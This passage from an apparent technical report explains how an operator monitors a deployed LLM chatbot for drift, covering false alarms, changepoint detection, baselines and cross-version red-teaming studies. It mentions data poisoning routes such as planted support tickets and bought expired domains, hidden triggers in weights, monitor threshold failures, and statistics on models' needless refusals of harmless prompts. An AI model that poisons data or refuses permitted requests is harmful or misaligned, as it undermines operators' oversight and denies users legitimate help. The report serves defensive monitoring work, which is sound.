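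These studies also count false alarms differently. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe conversations that the monitor flags, and measures delay as a fraction of the conversation. At a 5% rate, a service with 10,000 safe conversations a day would have 500 false alarms daily, whereas the bank's weekly chart raises one in several years.

### Many behaviours at once

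The bank will want to monitor more than one behaviour. Suppose it tracks 20 behaviours, each with 500 probes a week, a 2% failure rate and a limit of 20 failures. Each chart raises a false alarm about once in six years, so if the charts are independent, the bank will get a false alarm about every 16 weeks.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of charts. Raising each limit from 20 failures to 24 reduces false alarms across all the charts to about one in ten years, but the chance of catching a jump to 5% in the first week falls from 87% to about 61%. An operator can reduce this loss by keeping the lower limit and repeating the probes for any behaviour that crosses it. If nothing has changed, this requires another 500 probes about every 16 weeks.

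An operator can also combine behaviours by splitting the starting money among the 20 bets and watching the total. The guarantee holds even if the behaviours are related. Richter and colleagues note that their test can also use several scores at once, but with a single tolerance for all of them, so an operator who wants to allow more change in tone than in data leaks has to run separate tests and apply a correction such as Bonferroni's.

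The number of false alarms also depends on how often each monitor can trigger. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read an agent's internal activity and can raise an alarm several times during one task. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7 to 20% in testing. At a stricter 5% target, one monitor caught none of 38 harmful cases, even though its AUC was 0.922. The operator should therefore set the threshold using complete tasks and check how many real failures it still catches.

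The hourly survey in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* covered 189 endpoints, which amounts to about 1.66 million decisions a year. At that rate, an upper limit of three sigma would produce about 2,200 false alarms a year even if the data were normally distributed.

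## Telling a jump from a slope and deciding what to do

When a chart raises an alarm, the bank's chatbot is probably failing more often than before, but the bank can't yet tell whether the failure rate jumped in one day or crept up over months. The difference matters because only a jump has a date to compare with the change logs. Distinguishing the two takes far more data than detecting a change, so the bank often has to respond before it knows which one happened.

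### Comparing rival descriptions

The standard approach is to fit several descriptions to the same series, such as no change, a straight slope, one step and two steps. For each one, software finds the levels, slopes and dates that leave the smallest squared errors. Two steps always fit at least as well as one, even if the second step only follows noise, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, use the Bayesian Information Criterion:

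BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted description, k is the number of fitted quantities and n is the number of readings. The preferred description is the one with the lowest BIC. If the noise has a known, constant standard deviation σ, the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by σ², plus a constant that is the same for every description.

Suppose the chatbot's failure rate rises overnight from 2% to 3%, halfway through a 24-week series. With 500 probes a week, σ is about 0.7 percentage points. The table shows the misfit each description would leave if the readings had no random error.

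| Description | Fitted quantities | Misfit | Penalty | Total | Total with 2,000 probes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 15.5 | 52.4 |
| Straight slope | 2 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 18.6 |
| One step | 3 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Two steps | 5 | 0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021) convert such totals into probabilities in *Changepoint Detection*. Each description gets a weight of exp(−d/2), where d is the gap between its total and the lowest one, and its probability is its share of all the weights. With 500 probes a week, the slope gets 49% and the single step 47%, although the true change is a step. Random error would typically move the gap between their totals by three or four points in either direction. Six months of data at 500 probes a week are therefore enough to show that the rate probably changed, but provide almost no evidence of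 whether it changed gradually or in a step. With 2,000 probes a week, the single step gets 95%.

### Why shape takes four times the data

A straight line imitates a step surprisingly well. Let time u run from −½ to ½ across the window, with a step of height Δ in the middle. The rate s(u) is then Δ/2 below its average in the first half and Δ/2 above it in the second, so its variance is Δ²/4. The best-fitting line has the slope

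b = ∫u s(u) du / ∫u² du = (Δ/8) / (1/12) = 3Δ/2

The variance along that line is b²/12 = 3Δ²/16, which is three-quarters of Δ²/4.

With N readings, the evidence that the mean moved is NΔ²/4σ². Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, call the square root of this quantity the energy of a change point. If the mean moved in a step, a straight line accounts for three-quarters of that evidence, which leaves only NΔ²/16σ² to show that the change was a step. The operator therefore needs four times as many readings, or four times as many probes in each reading, to have as much evidence of a step as they had that the mean moved. The same ratio applies when the true change is a straight slope, because a single step explains three-quarters of its variation.

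The factor of four applies only when the step is in the middle of the window. If a fraction p of the window comes before the step, a straight line explains 3p(1 − p) of the variation, which is only 27% when p is 0.1. In that case, a better alternative to test against the step than a straight line across the whole window is a rate that stays flat and then starts to climb, which *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes* (2026) calls delayed gradual change.

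Waiting longer hardly helps to tell a jump from a short climb if the climb levels off. The two look the same before and after the transition, so only readings taken during it can separate them. With 500 probes a week, a rise from 2% to 5% has to take about seven weeks for the probe bank to distinguish it reliably from a jump.

The penalty can also favour the wrong shape. Shi and colleagues simulated 500 series with the same gentle trend and noise as the Central England temperature record since 1772. BIC selected the correct model, which includes a trend, in only 18% of them. In the rest it selected a series of flat steps, which can approximate a weak trend. In *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025), BIC correctly identified 85% of simulated series made of two line segments. Since accuracy varies this much, an operator should simulate jumps and slopes of the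 size it observed, with the noise level of its own data, and count how often the method identifies them correctly.

Telling a jump from a slope is harder when noise carries over from one week to the next, because a run of high readings can look like either. Grantham and colleagues describe an apparent recent surge in global warming that is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for a correlation of about 0.53 between successive errors. With that much correlation, 24 weekly readings estimate the average about as precisely as seven independent ones. A monitor can have the same problem if, for example, a judge's mistakes persist for several weeks.

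An operator who can't tell whether a change was abrupt or gradual can still check whether behaviour has moved too far. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) tests for a deviation larger than a chosen tolerance in a series that may both change gradually and jump, without trying to locate the jumps.

### Putting an interval on the date

If a single step fits the data best, the operator needs a range of plausible dates as well as the best estimate. Verzelen and colleagues show that once a step is clearly detectable, the error in its date is of the order of (σ/Δ)² readings, where σ is the noise in each reading and Δ is the size of the step, however long the series is. Halving the size of the step makes the error about four times as large. Another year of data after the step does little to narrow the range, but using more probes in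 each reading narrows it by reducing σ.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, build an interval for the date of the change from the data collected by the time of the alarm. Their method tests every date up to the alarm as a possible change point and keeps those that the data do not rule out. It works with any alarm rule, including a CUSUM chart, but the basic version requires the operator to know how the scores were distributed before the change. The guaranteed coverage, such as 95%, applies only when the alarm is genuine. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can guarantee coverage without this condition for a chart that eventually raises a false alarm, because a false alarm has no change date to find.

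Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests*, start from a finished series and any estimate of the date. Their method, CLONE, works as follows:

1. Split the series into odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, and estimate the date from the odd ones.
2. Take a wide window of even-numbered readings around that date, and use a permutation test to check whether their order matters.
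3. If it does, the window probably contains the change, so shrink the window, for example by half, and test again.
4. When a test no longer finds a difference, report the previous window.

Weekly readings limit how precisely a change can be dated. Near the middle of a 24-week series, a 90% interval cannot be shorter than ten weeks if the test compares averages before and after the estimated date. Four readings can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so the p-value can't fall below one in six. If the bank divides the same probes into daily batches, the minimum length falls to ten days, though noise may keep the interval wider.

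Both methods assume one abrupt change. If the behaviour drifted gradually over a long period, CLONE could return a narrow interval around a day when nothing in particular happened, so the operator should check whether a jump or a slope fits the data better before relying on a date.

### How measurement can disguise the shape

Suppose the failure rate jumps from 2% to 5% on a Thursday morning, and the bank probes daily but plots averages from Monday to Sunday. The average for that week is 3.7%, so the rate appears to climb over two weeks. A four-week moving average stretches the climb to about a month. If the bank recorded the time of each answer, it can replot the data by day, and the rise will show up within a single day unless it really was gradual.

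Averaging over different users or servers can also make a sudden change look gradual. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that neuroscientists came to see learning as gradual partly because they averaged results from animals that had each improved suddenly, but at different times. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* makes the same point about people who discover a rule at different moments. Moore and Kuchibhotla recommend lining up each animal's record at the point where it reached a set standard before averaging. An operator can do the same with records from test accounts, regions or servers.

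An individual record can't always show whether a change was a jump or a slope. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* fitted steps and ramps to a brain signal on single trials. Steps fitted best on about half the trials and ramps on the other half, so the researchers had to rely on other evidence to argue for ramps.

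Sparse sampling causes the opposite mistake, making a steady rise look like a jump. If the bank measures 2% in March and 5% in June, no analysis of those two readings can show which occurred. Frequent change tests, or stored live requests sorted by type, may show what happened between March and June.

A series of small updates is the hardest case. Suppose twelve updates, four weeks apart, each raise the failure rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Even if the operator knows all the dates, the steps stay so close to a straight slope that telling the two apart after a year would take about 10,000 probes a week. The lightweight change tests are more useful here because they compare the model's outputs directly. If they raise alarms on release days and find nothing in between, the apparent slope is a series of small jumps.

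### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout follows the mixture formula from the first section. With a share f_t of traffic on the new version at time t, the probability of output y for request x is

P_t(y | x) = (1 − f_t) P_old(y | x) + f_t P_new(y | x)

If the old version fails on 2% of probes and the new one on 5%, the average failure rate is 2% plus 3f_t percentage points, where f_t is the fraction of traffic on the new version. The average rises from 2.3% when a tenth of traffic has moved to 3.5% when half has. This understates the risk from an attacker whose account is already on the new version, who succeeds 5% of the time from the first day.

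The bank cannot use pooled results to distinguish a half-finished rollout from a single model that fails 3.5% of the time. If each account stays on one version, it can distinguish them by comparing failure counts across accounts. Suppose it sends 200 probes from each of 20 test accounts. A single model would produce about seven failures per account. In a half-finished rollout, half the accounts would average four failures and the other half ten, so the variance between accounts would be more than twice what chance alone produces.

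The better remedy is to identify the model behind each response or account. A version label in the reply may do this, if the provider supplies a reliable one. Otherwise the operator can run a change test from each account, record when its answers switch, and measure the old and new versions separately. If both failure rates are constant, only the share of traffic going to each version is changing. If accounts get worse together without switching, the system is drifting gradually. When the provider assigns each request to a version separately, testing by account doesn't work, and the operator needs a label or fingerprint for every response.

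### Finding the cause

Replaying fixed inputs removes input drift from the comparison. The operator can then restore one part of the old system at a time and see whether the failure rate returns to its earlier level.

| Replay | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same probes, new round | Old failure rate, and live traffic looks normal | A false alarm or a temporary fault |
| Same probes, new round | Old failure rate, but live failures stay high | New kinds of request |
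| Old stored answers, current judge | More failures than before | The judge |
| Same probes, old system prompt | Old failure rate | An edit to the prompt |
| Same probes, empty memory and old documents | Old failure rate | Stored data |
| Same probes sent to the API without the operator's prompt or tools | Worse than an earlier replay of this kind | The provider's model, filters or servers |

A partial recovery suggests more than one cause. Replays have limits when the fault is on the provider's side. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that its test cannot distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change.

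The operator should then compare the interval for the date with its logs of releases and of changes to prompts, filter settings and other configuration. A match within a ten-week interval is weak evidence, because a team that changes something every week will find ten possible causes. Undoing the changes one at a time in a test environment is slower but gives stronger evidence.

A second system can serve as a control. For the English temperature record, Shi and colleagues suggest subtracting one station's readings from another's for every pair of its 15 weather stations, which gives 105 series of differences. Changes in the climate mostly cancel out, so a remaining jump suggests that a station moved or replaced an instrument. An operator can run the same probes on another deployment of the same model. If both get worse, the cause is probably something they share, such as the provider or the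 judge. If only one does, the operator should check that deployment's prompt, documents and tools.

### Whether a sudden change means an attack

As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners say in their 2025 data security guidance, also published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), that gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to mean that somebody is trying to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly.

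The rule is a poor guide for hosted language models because their providers cause so many harmless jumps. The survey of 189 endpoints found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint a year. If none of those were attacks, and an attacker caused one more jump per endpoint every ten years, about nine in ten jumps would be harmless. The guidance's first example of data drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would also cause a jump.

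xAI blamed two of Grok's three abrupt changes in 2025 on unauthorised edits and the third on a faulty update, so an investigator could not have distinguished between these causes by the abruptness of the change alone.

Attacks can also be slow. Someone who can file support tickets could add one misleading ticket a week to the material a chatbot retrieves, and an attacker who knows about the alarm has good reason to be patient. The provider's release schedule determines when other attacks take effect. The guidance describes how an attacker can buy expired web domains that a training dataset links to, in some cases for as little as $60 in total, and replace their contents. If the poisoned data changed a model's behaviour, customers would notice the change on an ordinary release day.

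Records of who changed what are better evidence than the shape of a chart. The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes, which reveal altered files, and a signed log of data changes that nobody can alter without detection. An unauthorised entry or a mismatched hash justifies treating even a tiny, gradual change as a possible attack. A clean log does not rule out an attack, because it covers only the parts the operator controls.

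### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A jump that follows the operator's own change | Roll back that change and retest |
| A jump that comes from the provider | Switch to an earlier version if one is available, or tighten filters and permissions |
| A slope that comes from memory or documents | Isolate recent material and restore an older copy |
| Signs of tampering | Isolate the affected parts, save the evidence and revoke the access used |
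| A rollout in progress | Test the new version separately and keep sensitive tasks on the old one if possible |
| New kinds of request | Tighten filters and add the new requests to the probes |
| An understood and acceptable change | Retest and set a new baseline |

The bank should take some of these steps before it has a diagnosis. If a chatbot may be leaking records or issuing unauthorised refunds, the bank can, within minutes, restrict its database access or require a person to approve refunds, and can reverse either step just as easily. Before rolling anything back, it should save the current prompt, memory, documents and logs, because restoring the old system can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

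When drift is gradual, the operator has no obvious version to restore, but saved copies can narrow the search. With 52 weekly copies of the document store, the operator tests the middle one and keeps halving the range. If one poisoned file causes most of the failures, about six rounds will find the week it arrived. If failures climb steadily from copy to copy, no single file is the cause, and the operator may have to limit how much old material the model reads.

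To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix has returned the rate from 3% to 2%, the bank needs about 3,800 independent probes before the fix and as many after it. Both measurements should use new rounds, because the readings that triggered the alarm were probably high partly by chance and would make any fix look better than it was.

A new baseline is appropriate only when the operator knows what changed and accepts the new failure rate. Resetting the chart just to stop the alarm would make the weakened behaviour the standard for every later comparison.

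## Setting a baseline for a system that keeps being updated

The charts in the earlier examples compare the failure rate of the bank's chatbot with a baseline of 2%, measured when it went live. If the provider updates the model every month, that baseline soon describes a model that is no longer in use. The bank can keep the original baseline, replace it every week, or replace it with each new version, and each choice hides a different kind of change. Some operators may have no baseline at all, judging by what participants said at NIST's workshops.

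### Fixed, rolling and per-version baselines

A fixed baseline is the behaviour measured at certification, when the organisation fully tested and approved the system. A rolling baseline is the average behaviour over recent weeks, say the last four. A per-version baseline is measured again whenever the model changes and kept until the next change.

| Baseline | What it catches | What it misses | Other drawback |
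|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Jumps, and slopes once they add up | The loss of improvements made since the certified date | Intended changes can keep the alarm on |
| Rolling | Jumps, in the first week or two | Slopes | After a month, a worse level counts as normal |
| Per version | Jumps and slopes within one version | Differences between versions | The operator has to know when the version changed |

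Suppose one update cuts the chatbot's failure rate from 2% to 0.5% and a second raises it back to 2%. The second update quadrupled the failure rate, but a chart with a fixed baseline of 2% still shows the system performing as certified.

A rolling baseline can reveal a jump only for a short time, because the baseline soon absorbs the new rate. If the rate jumps from 2% to 5%, the first week's reading is 3 points above the average of the previous four weeks. The gap shrinks to 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 points over the next three weeks, and in the fifth week it is zero. If nobody acted on the first alarm, the chart no longer shows a problem, and a later repair looks like an unusual fall.

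DeepSeek's alias received a new release about every two months, so a bank that needed four weeks of probes to record a baseline for each version would spend about half of each version's life doing so. Any drift during those weeks would become part of the baseline. The bank also can't rely on version labels to decide when to start a new baseline, because a label can change without an update or stay the same through one.

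### A year of decline on a rolling baseline

Suppose the chatbot's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The previous four weeks lie on average 2.5 weeks back, so this week's expected rate is 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 points above their mean. The gap is the same in week 50 as in week 10. With 500 probes a week, the noise in the comparison is

0.63 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.70 points

Over a year, the failure rate rises from 2% to 7.2%. If the bank sets its limit at three standard errors and recalculates the standard error as the rate rises, it has about a 15% chance of getting at least one alarm that year, assuming the readings follow a bell curve. The chance would be 7% if the system never changed.

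If the bank left the limit at the original 2.1 points, it would get about two alarms, mostly late in the year, because weekly counts vary more when failures are common. The expected gap on the chart would still be only a quarter of a point, so the bank could easily attribute both alarms to chance.

Even a 26-week window would not give a reliable alarm. The expected gap for a window of w weeks is the weekly rise times (w + 1)/2, or 1.35 points for 26 weeks, which is only about 1.4 standard errors halfway through the year. The window would also take six months to adjust to any change the bank had accepted. If the baseline stays at the original 2%, the gap keeps growing, and the CUSUM chart described earlier typically raises an alarm by week 10.

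### Small steps between versions

An operator who compares each version only with the one before has the same problem. The drift statistic in *RADE*, mentioned at the start, is

D(t, t + 1) = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x.

Suppose the provider updates the model every four weeks, and each update makes the chatbot fail on two more of the 500 probes. D is 2/500, or 0.4%, for each update. After 13 updates the chatbot fails on 36 probes instead of 10, so the failure rate has again risen from 2% to 7.2%. D between the first and last versions is 5.2%, thirteen times as large as for any single update.

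The total change can't be larger than the sum of the steps, because if the first and last versions differ on a probe, some update in between must have changed the outcome. But it can be much smaller. If every update flipped the outcomes of the same two probes, each step would still be 0.4%, but the total would be zero after an even number of updates. The operator therefore has to compare the first and last versions directly. This requires only the first version's stored outcomes on the same probes, so it takes almost no extra work.

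Two runs of an unchanged system can also disagree, and this noise can hide a step of 0.4%. If 20 of the 500 probes each fail half the time, an average of 10 will give different results between two runs, so D averages 2% even with no change. The operator should therefore compare how often each probe fails over several runs, not single outcomes.

*RADE* describes two other limits of D. D also rises when an update improves outcomes, so a value above zero does not by itself indicate a failure. D also ignores the content of an answer. If both versions answer a billing question but the new one adds another customer's address, both outcomes count as "answer". The paper therefore recommends scoring the content as well. It also recommends testing every update, including updates to tools and document indexes, on both a set of requests reused across updates and a fresh set.

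### What happened in simulations of medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of accumulated decline bio-creep. Regulators can approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, a series of drugs can all pass even though each is slightly worse than the last.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could pass if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 points. They ran each simulation 50 times with different approval rules.

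In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. A rule that compared updates only with the latest approved version let through about nine of them, and both measures fell from 79% to 72%. Comparing updates with the original version instead kept both at 78%.

In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better. The comparison with the original did badly, finishing at 75% on both measures, because an update could lose most of the earlier gains and still pass. The comparison with the latest version finished at 80%.

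As a remedy, Feng and colleagues compare each update with every version approved so far. Their rule tests the update against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so the threshold for each test does not have to become stricter as the list of versions grows. The rule finished at about 78% in the first simulation and 80% in the second.

The strict rule slows improvement. When every proposed update raised both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75% under the strict rule, 77% under the comparison with the latest version, and 79% under a rule that approved everything. The strict rule also worked poorly when the models' relative performance kept changing over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

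An approval rule of this kind requires evidence that an update is acceptable, whereas a drift alarm requires evidence of a problem. With too few probes, an approval test therefore blocks the update, while an alarm doesn't go off. Suppose the bank wants evidence that a new version's failure rate is no more than one percentage point above the old version's 2%. If the two rates are equal, the bank needs about 2,400 independent probes of each version for the new version to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level.

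### A fixed anchor and a cumulative limit

The easiest remedy is to keep a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one. Both use the same weekly probes, and comparing results with both gives more information about a change than using either alone.

| Compared with the last four weeks | Compared with the certified version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | A recent jump |
| About the same | Worse | A slope, or a jump more than a month ago |
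| Worse | About the same | The recent loss of an earlier improvement |
| About the same | Better | An earlier improvement that has lasted |

Running both charts adds their false alarms together, and somebody has to explain each lasting difference from the certified version.

The bank can also limit the total change, for example by requiring that the failure rate never be more than 2 points above the certified 2%. In the example with 13 updates, the chatbot reaches that limit after the fifth. If the bank pools the four weekly rounds for each version, it has 2,000 probes per version to compare. The total rise of 2 points is then 3.7 standard errors, while the 0.4-point rise from a single update is less than one standard error.

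Harmless changes can also use up the allowance, and the bank then has to pay for a full retest or justify a higher limit. *RADE* applies a stricter rule to severe failures, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. The operator sets a maximum probability for each kind of severe failure, and no gain in usefulness can compensate for exceeding it. These maximums are not defined relative to an earlier version of the system, so they stay the same across updates unless somebody deliberately raises them.

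Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would show when an improvement has been lost, but a bank that uses its best week as the baseline will pick one whose reading was low by chance. If the true rate is always 2%, the lowest of twelve weekly readings will be about 1% on average, and later readings near 2% will make the system seem to have got worse. Averaging all of each version's rounds before choosing the best version reduces this bias.

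### Running two versions side by side

This month's results can differ from last year's because the servers, the judge or the probes have changed. Running the old and new versions on the same probes at the same time removes most of these effects. Because readings varied between server instances, Kaplan made most comparisons between versions on the same server and ran the unmodified model in every session as a control.

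A customer of a hosted service can't choose the server, but it can send each probe to both versions within a few minutes and vary which version goes first. Running each version twice to measure the noise raises the bank's weekly requests from 500 to 2,000. The bank needs to do this only around an update, and can do it only while the provider offers both versions.

### Replacing probes and judges

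Probes leak and go out of date, so the bank will have to replace some of them. Suppose it replaces all 500 every quarter. At each changeover it runs the old and new sets on the same model version, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like drift. It can then add up the changes measured on each set, but the error grows. Each quarter's change has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the total after four quarters has one of about 1.8. Adding the changes also makes sense only if a one-point rise means the same on the old and new sets, which is doubtful if the new probes are harder.

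If the bank instead keeps 200 probes throughout, evaluators can compare the first and last versions directly, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The bank then covers fewer new attacks, because those 200 places are taken.

The choice of common probes also matters. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models with 400 fixed harmful requests, and with software that searched for prompts that would draw harmful answers from each generation. Between the first generation and the fourth, the share of harmful answers fell from 21.3% to 12.3% with the adapted prompts, but only from 5.2% to 4.6% with the fixed requests.

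Prompts adapted to one generation rarely worked on another. An operator who had built a probe set from prompts adapted to Gemma 2 would have measured a fall from 19% to below 7% on moving to Gemma 3, and would probably have reported an improvement. But when the software adapted its prompts to Gemma 3, the figure was 33.7%. The old probes mostly failed on Gemma 3 because the software had selected them for working on a different model. The common probes should therefore include requests that nobody chose for their success against the current version, and the bank should commission new attacks for each major update.

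Mitra ran the search only three times per generation, which is too few for statistical significance, although Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run.

When the judge changes, the bank should relabel its stored answers with the new judge. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges label the same answers from 21 open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, the judges gave similar refusal rates on harmless prompts, 8.6% and 8.7%, but one found harmful answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts and the other to 1.12%. A bank that switched from the first judge to the second without relabelling would record a tenfold increase in harmful answers even though the model had not changed.

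Relabelling a year of weekly rounds takes 26,000 judge calls. The bank should keep the old labels too, because they show why it did or did not act at the time. Kaplan also rescored stored answers, using a second judge that graded them from 1 to 7. The finer scale added little because 97% of the answers from the copy trained on correct advice already had the top grade.

### When the provider retires the old model

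Once a provider withdraws a model, the bank can no longer run it beside the new one, put new questions to it or roll back to it. The bank can still use the stored answers to compare versions on the old probes, and it can relabel those answers with a new judge, but it has no answers from the old model to probes written later. If the old model was withdrawn in May and a new kind of attack appears in June, the bank can measure how often the attack works now but not whether the system has become more vulnerable to it.

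Before the shutdown, the bank can send the old model a last, large round of probes and store the answers. This round can include the usual probes and several thousand new ones. When current probes leak or go out of date, the bank can replace them from this reserve, and it will already have the old model's answers to the replacements.

A second hosting company may offer the model for longer, as Amazon's Bedrock did with Claude 3 Haiku, but its filters and serving software may differ. The bank should run the same probes through both companies while both still offer the model, to measure the difference. With an open-weight model, the bank can keep a copy of the weights, serving software and settings it used.

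If the provider withdraws the model without warning and the bank has stored nothing, the bank has to begin a new series. It should mark the break on the chart and rely on absolute limits until it has a new baseline.

### Changes the operator wanted

Some updates are meant to change what a model refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts that sounded risky, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.7%. On the same benchmark, the share of toxic prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 0.30% to 0.46%, which is well within the margin of error, so the update would be an improvement for most operators.

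A monitor that tracked only total refusals would show a sharp fall, which an operator could not distinguish from a loss of safety. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rates of needless refusals and harmful answers was −0.03, so an operator cannot infer one rate from the other. Airavata, a model from India, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of the toxic ones. The bank therefore needs separate charts for harmless and harmful requests.

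Before an update, the bank can write down which rates it expects to change and by how much. If needless refusals fall as planned, it records the fall and resets the baseline for that chart alone. The charts for harmful requests and data leaks keep their old baselines, so that the bank doesn't accept an unwelcome change in those behaviours along with the welcome one.

Harmless-looking updates can bring unwelcome changes. When Kaplan fine-tuned models on correct medical advice only, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. These figures come from 35 requests. Llama's drop was about equal to the smallest change the test could reliably detect, and Qwen's was not much larger, so the true sizes are uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen's drop of 9 points was too small to distinguish from noise.

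### A baseline that was already compromised

If a company fine-tuned a model on its own correct data and recorded the baseline afterwards, the baseline would already include any loss of refusals like the one Kaplan measured, so later comparisons could not reveal it. The same is true of a poisoned document that was in the store on the first day, a hidden trigger in the weights, or a filter that never ran, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic. A rolling or per-version baseline would not help, because every later reading would contain the same fault.

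To find such a fault, the operator needs to compare the system with something outside the series. The operator can run the same probes on the original model, as it was before fine-tuning, or on a clean copy of the system that has an empty memory and documents taken from their original sources. Absolute limits also help, because they don't depend on earlier results. For example, the system fails if it reveals an invented customer record that it should never disclose.

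A repair will then appear on the chart as a sudden improvement. If the chart has a lower limit as well as an upper one, the drop triggers an alarm, and someone can check whether the earlier readings were bad and whether attackers had been exploiting the fault.

### How much safety behaviour moves between versions

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how far an old baseline applies to a new version. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four commercial models and later to their successors, and had people rate how harmful the answers were. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that refusal and compliance are stable within model families.

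| Versions compared | Measure | Results in order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Attack success | 19%, 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | Attack success | 9%, 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | Attack success | 62%, 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | Attack success | 39%, 34% |
| Llama 2, 3, 3.1 (7B or 8B) | Needless refusals, ToxiGen benchmark | 6.6%, 17.1%, 8.6% |
| Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 (7B) | Needless refusals, ToxiGen benchmark | 3.2%, 2.7%, 3.3% |
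| Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 (7B) | Harmful answers, OR-Bench benchmark | 4.3%, 0.3%, 0.2% |
| Gemma 1, 2, 3, 4 | Harmful answers, adapted prompts | 21%, 19%, 34%, 12% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how "stable" is defined. Al Hasan and Biswas compare changes within a family with the differences between families, which are large: needless refusals on OR-Bench range from under 1% to 41%. In discussing Llama, they mention the rise from 6.6% to 8.6% but not the 17.1% rate of Llama 3, which came in between. A bank that had adopted each version in turn would have seen needless refusals rise by 10.5 points and then fall by 8.5. Their test of differences between families also covered few generations and did not reach statistical significance.

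Ford and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that model families keep their relative positions. Pixtral was the most vulnerable family and Claude the least vulnerable in both rounds, even though the attack success rate against Claude doubled.

The choice of prompts explains part of the remaining contrast. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, the Llama and Qwen models in the table gave harmful answers to at most 0.11% of toxic prompts, so the rate could hardly fall further. Ford and colleagues' prompts came from 26 experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them, and left room for the rate to rise or fall. The choice of prompts also affected Mitra's results. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the share of harmful answers rose by 6 points on the fixed requests and by 15 with adapted prompts.

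The studies also tested different models. Ford and colleagues tested hosted services, which may include filters, while Al Hasan and Biswas ran open weights themselves. Qwen is the only family in both studies, in different versions, and it changed least in Ford and colleagues' results. Some of their pairs are not straightforward updates, since Pixtral Large is a much bigger model than Pixtral 12B.

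The time between releases explains less of the change in behaviour. Needless refusals on ToxiGen halved between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which came out three months apart. Both studies compare separate releases, so neither measures how far a single deployed version drifts from week to week.

Ford and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. For GPT-4o, the main text reports success rates of 4% for text prompts and 7% for prompts with images, while the appendix, which the table above follows, reports 30% and 9%. Using the main text's figures, the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would be about 21 percentage points instead of 8, and Qwen's improvement would disappear. The evidence that success rates rose for GPT and Claude is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they rose.

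The raters changed too, from a panel of 17 to one of 12. The second panel gave 34,848 ratings, exactly twelve for each of the 2,904 new answers, so it did not rerate any of the old ones. A stricter panel could account for some of the rise in attack success, but not for the falls for Pixtral and Qwen. Having the new panel rate a few hundred old answers would have shown how much stricter or more lenient it was.

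A bank that moves to a new version in the same model family can use the old failure rates as a first guess, but not as a baseline. The overall changes in Ford and colleagues' appendix are 5 to 10 points, all above the 2-point limit in the bank's example, and the changes for particular kinds of attack can be larger. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% to 27%, while that of text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. If the bank's customers could upload images but its probes contained only text, the bank would have recorded this change as a slight improvement.
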